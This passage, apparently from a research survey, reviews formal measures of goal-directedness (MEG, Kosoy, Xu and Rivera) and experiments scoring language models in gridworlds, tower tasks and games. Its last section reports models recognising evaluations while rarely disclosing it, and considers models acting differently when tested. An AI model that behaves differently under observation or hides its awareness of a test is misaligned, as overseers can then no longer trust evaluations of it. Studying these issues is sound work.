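Orseau and colleagues note that people may be tempted to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but that the temptation fades once they have a rule such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They did not test whether the wall-follower has the goal of avoiding walls or of staying near them, because all four candidate goals in their experiment were balloons.

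A Boltzmann score against chance could easily favour such a goal. Suppose a mouse walks 20 squares along a straight wall and stops in a corner. At nearly every step, three of its four moves would keep it beside the wall: forwards, backwards, and into the wall, which leaves it where it is. A model mouse that always stays by the wall gives each of these moves a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/4 under random movement. The real mouse therefore scores about 20 × ln(4/3), or 5.8 nats, for wanting to be near walls, which means its path is about 300 times as probable under this model as under random movement.

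The rule "keep going" predicts the same walk much better. The loss is 27.7 nats for uniform guessing, 22.0 for the wall-loving model, and only 7.5 for a device like those of Orseau and colleagues, which has to learn the rule from the record. If this device replaced uniform guessing as the baseline, the wall-loving model's score would fall from 5.8 to −14.5.

Searching over many goals makes the problem worse. The goal of reaching that particular corner explains every step, so the mouse gets the maximum MEG score of 27.7 nats. In the Bayesian comparison, this goal has a loss of ln 21, or 3.0 nats, averaged over epsilon. If the room has 400 squares and each is equally likely to be the goal, the prior adds ln 400, or 6.0, for a total of 9.0. The comparison then favors the device by nearly five to one, because it penalizes the observer's choice of the corner from 400 possible goals, whereas MEG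 does not.

### Probability as description length

Equal weights work for four balloons or 400 squares, but not for an unlimited set of rules and goals. The usual solution is to give shorter descriptions more weight. An efficient code describes an event of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so dividing a loss in nats by ln 2 gives its length in bits. The straight trip to the balloon takes 26.2 bits to describe as a device's behaviour and 16.3 bits as an agent's.

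Conversely, if a rule takes ℓ bits to write as a program, an observer can give it a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. The *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, does this for every program in some programming language. Orseau and colleagues recommend it as the ideal device mixture, if one ignores the limits of computation. If the true rule takes 100 bits, the mixture gives it a weight of 2^−100, so the mixture's total loss exceeds the rule's own loss by at most 100 bits, however long the record is.

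This guarantee also limits how far the agent description can outscore the device mixture. One program in the mixture is a general-purpose planner with the goal attached. It makes the same predictions as the agent description and is longer than the goal by only the length of the planner. If the planner takes 500 bits, the agent description can never lead by more than 500 bits. The trivial fit limits a device's lead, because a goal can contain a copy of any deterministic device and reward whatever that device would do, using only a few extra instructions.

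The comparison is still useful when a constant limits the goal description's advantage, since even a 20-bit advantage corresponds to odds of about a million to one. But the size of the constant depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planner, the goal description can have almost no advantage.

Nozick's Martians had the same kind of advantage. An observer with unlimited computing power gains little from the intentional stance, because they can always run the planner as one more mechanism. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 *speed prior* penalizes programs for running time as well as length. In one version, doubling a program's running time adds the same penalty as making it one bit longer. The mechanical description of a device that works out its moves by a long search then receives a large penalty, while the agent description still receives none for the search.

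Orseau and colleagues warn that this could make everything look like an agent, because any device could be described as a goal to avoid the penalty for time. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the goal's length, from ℓ to 2ℓ bits. A desire for cheese that takes 20 bits to describe would then get a penalty of 40 bits, while a goal that contained a 300-bit rule would get 600. They also mention a prior that reflects a particular observer's knowledge and computing power, under which two observers could reasonably disagree about the same system.

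### Goals simpler than the behaviour they explain

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a plan for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, measures how much more complicated a policy is than the goal it serves. Her formula is

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\ \min_{\pi' :\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi'}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi}[U]} K(\pi')\ -\ K(U,M)\right).$$

Here *K* is Kolmogorov complexity (shortest-program length), *U* is a candidate utility function, and *M* is a programming language. *M* determines which worlds the agent considers simple, and so its prior beliefs ζ_M. For each pair of *U* and *M*, one finds the length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the system, and subtracts the length of the goal and the beliefs. The score is the largest difference over all pairs.

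Kosoy's measure resembles MEG, despite the different notation. For a given goal and given beliefs, both scores depend on the system only through its expected utility. MEG is the smallest divergence from random behaviour needed to achieve that utility, and Kosoy's measure is the size of the smallest program that achieves it, minus a penalty for the goal. She also lists a variant that replaces the program size with the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the system, with simpler policies more likely to be drawn. This variant has the same form as Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation.

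Subtracting the goal's length prevents a trivial goal from raising the score. The goal of doing whatever the system does is about as long as the policy itself, so it adds nothing. A policy of always stepping left also scores almost nothing, because it is so short that there is little to subtract from. A computable policy's score can't exceed the policy's length by more than a constant, and Kosoy suggests interpreting the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. Changing the programming language used to measure *K* changes the score only by a constant.

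Kosoy therefore disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour and simplicity can't identify a goal. She looks for goals much shorter than the behaviour, which rules out their useless splits of behaviour into planner and reward. She doesn't expect a rock to have a well-defined goal under this method. She expects highly agentic systems to have one, but has no proof. She conjectured that an ideal policy would determine its utility function up to local changes of scale and zero point, but withdrew the conjecture as stated after a reader questioned it. Setting the utility to zero after an action the policy never takes leaves the policy optimal, so no one could detect the change from its behaviour.

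A more basic difficulty is that explicit planners can be very short. Suppose a Go-playing network takes a million bits to describe and the rules of Go take 10,000. A program that searches every possible continuation of the game needs only the rules and a few hundred more bits, and it plays perfectly. The network therefore scores at most a few hundred bits for the goal of winning, not the roughly 990,000 one might expect from subtracting the length of the rules from the length of the network. A commenter on Kosoy's post made the general form of this argument, and Kosoy agreed. She regards the formula as a toy model and expects a realistic version to penalize computation too. The exhaustive search would then require far too much computation to count as a simple substitute for the network.

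### Goals for patterns of cells

All these measures assume that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) drops that assumption. It models the world as a *cellular automaton*, a set of cells that change state simultaneously according to a fixed rule. An agent can only be a pattern in some of the cells, and nothing in the model marks which cells belong to it. Oesterheld wanted to define the welfare of everything in such a world, so he needed a way to assign preferences to any pattern.

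He treats a utility function *u* as a hypothesis about why the pattern is there, as if someone who wanted to maximise *u* had chosen it. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(u \mid \text{pattern}) = \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(\text{pattern})}.$$

The prior *P*(*u*) is higher for utility functions with shorter descriptions. The likelihood is higher for patterns that serve *u* better, but the likelihoods of all possible patterns must add up to one, so if many patterns serve a goal equally well, observing one of them is only weak evidence for that goal. For example, entropy increases with or without most patterns, so an increase in entropy is no evidence that increasing entropy is a pattern's goal.

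The rival hypothesis is indifference, a utility function that gives every history the same value. Suppose 1,000 patterns are possible and ten of them fully achieve some goal. A perfect chooser with that goal would pick each of the ten with probability 1/10, while an indifferent chooser would pick each with probability 1/1000. Finding one of the ten is therefore 100 times as likely under the goal as under indifference, which amounts to 6.6 bits of evidence for the goal. The goal is the better explanation only if its description is less than 6.6 bits longer than that of indifference.

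Oesterheld does not specify the likelihood, requiring only that the imagined chooser be approximately rational. The Boltzmann rule would be one way to complete his definition. An indifferent chooser would then pick at random, so the comparison would be MEG's comparison with chance plus a penalty for the goal's length. Even then, nobody could calculate the exact posterior, because it involves every computable utility function.

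### Policies that many rewards would produce

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a definition that researchers could compute more easily. They ask how likely a policy would be if someone had produced it by optimising a randomly chosen reward function, compared with choosing the policy itself at random. The ratio of the two probabilities is their score:

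$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimal for random rewards})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

For example, a mouse lives on two squares, A and B, and at each step it can stay or switch. It has four deterministic policies, so a random choice gives each a probability of 1/4. If each square instead gets a random reward, the best policy is to go to the square with the higher reward and stay there. That square is equally likely to be A or B, so each of these two policies has probability 1/2. This is twice its probability under a random choice, so its score is 2. Always staying put and always switching score zero, because neither is optimal whichever square has the higher reward.

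Like MEG, the logarithm of *G* is a gain in log-probability over chance, but it averages over reward functions instead of picking the best one, so a policy scores well if it suits many rewards. To favour simple goals, Xu and Rivera also draw *sparse* rewards, which are zero on most transitions. These rewards take less information to specify and tend to require planning several steps ahead. The ratio of a policy's probability under sparse rewards to its probability under dense ones measures how far the policy reflects a simple goal in particular.

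The ratio is estimated with a classifier because nobody can list all the reward functions. The classifier is trained on equal numbers of policies from the two methods to predict which method produced a given policy. If it gives a policy an 80% probability of coming from optimisation, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The main test used 10,000 random MDPs with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action was deterministic, and every state had an action that stayed put. Half of the MDPs had policies optimised for random rewards, and the other half had random policies. The most useful feature for telling the two apart was whether the policy stayed put, followed by how many other states were directly reachable from the states it visited. Optimised policies stayed put less and visited states with more others in direct reach. The difference in staying put is unsurprising, because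 a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of states on average, whereas an optimal one usually has a better state to go to.

The measure depends heavily on the structure of the environment. When Xu and Rivera drew transition probabilities at random and solved one such MDP for 10,000 reward functions, almost every reward function produced a different policy. Optimal policies were about as varied as random ones, even when the rewards were sparse. Even in the structured MDPs, their classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

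They then applied the idea to the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems. For some copies, the training loss covered every token, which they treated as the counterpart of dense rewards. For others, it covered only one or ten randomly chosen tokens, the counterpart of sparse rewards. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their internal activations on one set of problems. On copies trained with a different set, it ranked the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, then the ten-token models, then the dense ones.

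Xu and Rivera consider this preliminary evidence that goal-directedness classifiers can work for language models. However, their classifier detected how many tokens the training loss had covered. All the copies had learned to predict the text of mathematics problems, and Xu and Rivera did not test whether the copies whose loss covered fewer tokens pursued anything more persistently than the others.

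Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a model. Two systems can seek cheese by different internal means, so a classifier trained on one may miss the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese when all it represents internally is something yellow. To test whether goals leave a recognisable trace, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then used classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance.

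The experiment shows that finding goals in raw weights can be hard even in a simple case. It is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera, because they used activations instead of weights and compared fine-tuned copies of one model, which probably have similar internal layouts. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that a different kind of classifier might have succeeded. The objection does not affect the experiments on random MDPs, because the classifier in those experiments examined the policies themselves.

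The table sets these measures beside MEG.

| Measure | Input | Rival hypothesis | Noise model | Charge for complexity | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | A policy or recordings, and the ability to run other policies | Uniform guessing | Boltzmann, with β fitted | None, but the measurer can restrict the utility class | Computable in small MDPs; a neural-network search gives a lower bound |
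| Orseau and colleagues, gridworld version | One trajectory and a map | Rules that respond to the cell ahead and the last move | Epsilon-greedy, averaged over epsilon | Candidate goals share the prior equally | Computable |
| Orseau and colleagues, universal version | One trajectory | Every computable rule | Epsilon-greedy, averaged over epsilon | Each extra bit halves the prior | Not computable; a speed prior makes the device side computable |
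| Kosoy | The whole policy | The simplest policy that does at least as well | None | Subtracts the length of the goal and prior beliefs | Not computable |
| Oesterheld | A pattern of cells at one moment | Other goals, including indifference | Left open | Shorter utility functions get more prior weight | Not computable with a universal prior |
| Xu and Rivera | The whole policy, or a model's activations | A random policy, or one that is optimal for dense rewards | None, or policies close to optimal | Favours sparse rewards | Estimated with a classifier |

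## What has been measured in language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a MEG score for a language model. Xu and Rivera's classifier belongs to the same line of work, but in Llama 2 it detected how many tokens the training loss had covered. Other researchers have measured quantities close to MEG, and their experiments show what anyone computing a score for a language model would have to account for.

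### From text to moves

One could treat each token a model writes, a word or piece of a word, as an action, but the trivial fit is then a problem. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a model that always gave the same 100-token reply to a prompt would score 100 × ln 200,000, or 1,221 nats, for a utility function that rewards only that reply, even if the reply were gibberish.

Targets outside the text, such as whether a user's program now runs, avoid the trivial fit, but MEG is still hard to compute. Soft value iteration needs a value for every state the system could reach, and the state of a conversation is all the text so far. There are about 10⁵³⁰ possible 100-token replies, while CliffWorld has 40 squares. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be intractable in large environments. For now, an evaluator has to put the model in a small environment, let it write freely, and count only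 the moves it makes there.

### Sampling temperature is not β

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, then picks a token with probability proportional to exp(logit/*T*), where *T* is the sampling temperature. This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, with 1/*T* in place of β and logits in place of the values of actions. But logits need not reflect how well each action serves any goal.

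Suppose a model plays the mouse in the three-square grid, answers with a single token, and steps towards the cheese 80% of the time at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 4:1 to 16:1, so the model gets the cheese 94% of the time. Its best-fitting β doubles from 0.69 to 1.39 and its score rises from 0.19 to 0.47 nats, although the network is the same. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely action more consistently, which helps only if that action is a good one. A second model that steps towards the cheese only 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 would miss it every time at a temperature of zero.

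*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* queried its model at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 to vary the model's rationality. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) instead treat temperature as a confounder in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They ran every model at a temperature of 1 and note that their fitted rationality parameters mix the models' preferences with the providers' sampling settings. Treating temperature as a confounder is safer, but an evaluator can still score a model at the temperature people actually use, since the sampler is part of the system. The score then applies only to that temperature.

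Reasoning models are harder to measure because most of the randomness enters before the answer. Suppose a model reasons its way to the correct move in eight of ten runs and to a wrong move in the other two, and each time states its conclusion with probability 0.999. The token probabilities from any single run would make the policy look nearly deterministic. Arghal and colleagues found that the probability of the action token approaches 1 once the model has reasoned, so they estimated the policy from how often the model chose each action across repeated runs.

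### Estimating the score in a small maze

To make the estimate, an evaluator could give the model a maze with a single shortest route to the goal, ten moves long, and allow exactly ten moves. The evaluator would write out the maze as text, let the model reason before each move, and repeat the run 100 times. With four possible moves at each step, the model could score at most 10 ln 4, or 13.9 nats.

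If the language model reaches the goal in 90% of runs, the fitted Boltzmann model also reaches it 90% of the time. The fitted model spreads the other 10% evenly over the roughly one million sequences of moves that fail, and the score is 12.2 nats. The evaluator needs only the success rate to calculate this, because only expected utility affects a known-utility score.

Sampling error matters more than one might expect. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the success rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.5 nats. Nine successes in ten runs would give the same estimate, but with a standard error of about 1.5 nats.

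Searching for an unknown goal requires even more data, because the search also fits chance patterns in the model's behavior. If a model moves at random and the evaluator sees it leave a given square ten times, the observed frequencies will appear to predict its moves better than chance by about 0.17 nats per move, on average. Evaluators usually correct for this by fitting the utility function and β to half of the runs and computing the score on the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half don't raise a random mover's score.

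### Ability and effort

A model that fails in the maze may be bad at mazes or may not be trying hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) objects that earlier measures do not separate these two explanations, and includes MEG, which Everitt helped to develop, among them. The objection is correct for the known-utility score.

They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

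$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

A value of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. With four blocks to choose from, the best pair averages 17 cm. Suppose one model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. If a second model measures less accurately and can average at most 16.2 cm, it has a goal-directedness of 1 when it reaches that average. Both models would get the same MEG score for the goal of building a tall tower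 if they had the same options and the same average height.

Everitt and colleagues measure a model's capabilities by testing it on each part of the task separately. In one test, the model only has to estimate the height of a single block. It can measure the block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. They record the errors in the model's estimates, add errors of the same size to the true heights in a simulation, and stack the two blocks that then seem tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is the performance they expect if the model fully uses its capabilities.

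The other tasks are harder. In one, the model is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which tests whether it will work through enough arrangements. In another, it also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose and a 20% chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia appears. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

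Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They used 30 random seeds per task and three, four or five blocks. The most recent models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. All eight are now several generations old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the rankings.

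Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The longer text of the larger tasks did not explain the drop in performance.

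The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with a few exceptions, when they were ranked by how persistently they rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests that the measure reflects something about the model and not only the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Encouragement did not bring it close to its full ability.

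The formula works only if the model makes a full effort on the separate tests. If the first model in the tower example had also been careless when estimating single blocks, its apparent capability might have been 16.4 cm instead of 16.8, and its goal-directedness score would have risen from 0.67 to 0.86. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, which seems reasonable but is hard to verify.

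The measure is also limited to the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity effectively. The formula is undefined for Rajcic and Søgaard's stone, because the stone's best performance is the same as its random performance.

### A language model in a maze

The gridworld study by Arghal and colleagues is the closest thing to a MEG experiment on a language model, because it uses an MDP with a known goal and repeated runs. They tested GPT-OSS-20B on square grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with layouts ranging from no obstacles to a full maze. For each of the 30 combinations of size and obstacle level, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, at a temperature of 0.7. The model saw the whole grid as text and could make at most 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route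 required. They chose fully visible grids because even frontier models did badly when part of the grid was hidden, which would have made it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in full mazes. The model's choices also became more random. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as heading for the bottom right corner.

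However, lower accuracy can go with a higher score when the right moves are harder to pick by chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal, so perfect play scores about ln 2, or 0.69 nats per move. In a dense maze, often only one move is right. The model made more mistakes at the second-highest obstacle density, where it was 84% accurate, but that accuracy would score about 0.78 nats per move if there were always one right move and the wrong ones were equally bad.

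The experiments with keys tested whether the model pursued goals that nobody had given it. In the grids described earlier, a useless key drew the model off course. In a further experiment, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. If we treat the choice of route as a single decision between two equal options, the model scores about 0.06 nats for treating the key as a goal, which is weak compared with the maximum of 0.69. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned from games that keys mean progress.

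They also checked whether the model's wrong moves made sense given its internal representation of the grid. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the content of each square from the model's internal activations. The probe got about 70% of squares right, with a peak of 76% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe got 39%. The resulting maps were blurred, placing the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average but often missing walls.

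Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. An evaluator needs independent evidence of this kind before attributing a false belief to a system. It suggests that some of the model's errors came from a poor map and not from a weak pursuit of the goal, but how many is unclear, because a random move would often be optimal on the decoded map by luck. The decoded map was also a worse predictor overall than the real grid, with 82.5% of all moves optimal on the map and 87% in the grid. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

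Another probe predicted the model's first move from its activations 42% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. But the map became harder to decode from the activations after reasoning. Replacing activations changed the model's behaviour only when Arghal and colleagues replaced them in all layers at once. The probes therefore found information in the activations but did not establish that the model acts on it.

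A simpler way to learn what a model believes is to ask it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts for tasks they might fail and asked for their chances of success. It then tested whether each model accepted contracts whenever its stated chance was above some threshold, and fitted a utility function to the model's decisions. Under this method, a model that turns down a profitable contract because it underestimates its chances can still count as pursuing profit. The method works only if the model bases its decisions on the chances it states.

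### Preferences in words

The largest studies of noisy choice in language models measure stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders so that a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

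Their choice model is Thurstonian, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome's utility varies randomly from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome is higher at that moment. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

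where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, this gives 76%, close to the 73% of a Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The main difference is that each outcome has its own amount of noise, while the Boltzmann rule has a single β for all of them.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The fit is nontrivial because there are 124,750 possible pairs and only 1,000 numbers to adjust, and Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on held-out comparisons.

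However, a model could have consistent preferences without doing anything to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards testing whether models act on their preferences by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is better than chance even with only two options. But the models were still only stating a choice, so the result doesn't show whether they would act on it.

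Their accuracy figure is also more lenient than a log score. It counts a prediction as correct if it is on the right side of 50%, so a forecast of 51% counts as correct even when the model chooses that option 99% of the time. On a log score, that forecast scores only 0.02 nats better than guessing. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the same criterion on a smaller set of 144 scenarios, but asked about all 10,296 pairs ten times each. Such data would allow a proper test of the noise model.

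Studies of gambling tasks show that a model can choose consistently without showing good judgement. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted other tendencies and a choice-consistency parameter, which plays much the same role as β. DeepSeek's choices were highly consistent but strongly biased against boxes of one colour. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that four-parameter models of risky choice predicted the choices of reasoning models almost perfectly and those of conversational models much less well. Both studies had to allow for biases to get these fits, so a high consistency value does not mean that a model maximises its expected winnings.

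### A goal or a habit

Pechon-Elkins and Chun had language models play games against each other and fitted a rationality parameter to their moves. In one game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the opponent can challenge the claim. The fitted parameters ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. But the researchers predicted held-out choices at least as well with a fixed bluffing rate for each model (a device description, in Orseau and colleagues' terms) as with any version of the Boltzmann model they tried (an agent description).

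That comparison does not settle whether the models were trying to win, because the utility function in the fit came from an earlier description of the game and did not match the payoffs the models faced. The comparison does show that a positive rationality parameter is weak evidence of goal pursuit if nobody has compared the fit with that of a simple habit.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models cooperated in about 90% of rounds, yet their fitted rationality parameters were practically zero, which would normally mean random choice. This happened because the utility function used in the fit mostly favoured defection and the procedure did not allow the parameter to be negative, so the best fit available was zero. A utility function that valued cooperating for its own sake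 would score 0.37 nats per round, though this comes close to defining utility by what the models already do.

The first version of the study contained an error that anyone who scores models automatically could make. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and some reasoning models reached the limit before answering. The software silently replaced the missing answers with a fixed move. In the bluffing game this happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns, so the rationality parameter reported for Kimi K2 reflected the software's default move, not the model's choices. They found the problem themselves and withdrew the result. A goal-directedness score would have been just as vulnerable, because a constant move is perfectly predictable.

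The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the game's story with a dry description of the same incentives, GPT-4o mini's rate of bluffing on low numbers rose from 8% to 65–67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. A score for GPT-4o mini would therefore need to be based on tests with several wordings.

### Consistent and random errors

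When a model does something its developers did not want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 for a model whose errors are all random deviations from a correct average.

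The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was not only because harder questions take longer. Among runs on the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent than the shorter ones, with similar accuracy.

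Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they apparently learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

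Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure supports this only in part, because it measures the incoherent share of a model's error, not the amount of error. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks one on each run. If we measure error by squared distance, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy, so it is 0.6 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.9 for one that is right 90% of the time. The better model looks more incoherent because it is wrong less often. This can't explain the results for long reasoning, where incoherence rose without a gain in accuracy, but it makes comparisons between models of different ability harder to interpret.

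Bias doesn't prove that a model has the wrong goal either, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question probably has a misconception. A model's total Boltzmann score can grow with every decision, but its score per decision will fall if its actions become more erratic during a long task. An evaluator who tested only short tasks would then overestimate how goal-directed the model is on long ones.

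### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could distinguish evaluation prompts from real-use prompts. The probes also correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model represents these evaluations as artificial.

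If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, its score measures only how it behaves when it suspects one. A mouse that always goes for the cheese when nobody is watching, but chooses at random when somebody is, would score zero in every test, however many runs the evaluator collected. A score could also be too high, if a model works hard at its assigned task only while it thinks someone is grading it. Bellot and colleagues' bounds on predicting agents in new environments apply even to a perfectly rational agent that hides nothing, so a model that treats tests as a special case is even harder to predict.

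Evaluators can't reliably discard the runs in which a model suspected it was being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-deployment testing which indicates that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Recordings from real use would avoid much of the problem, but MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a gridworld and often impossible with real users.
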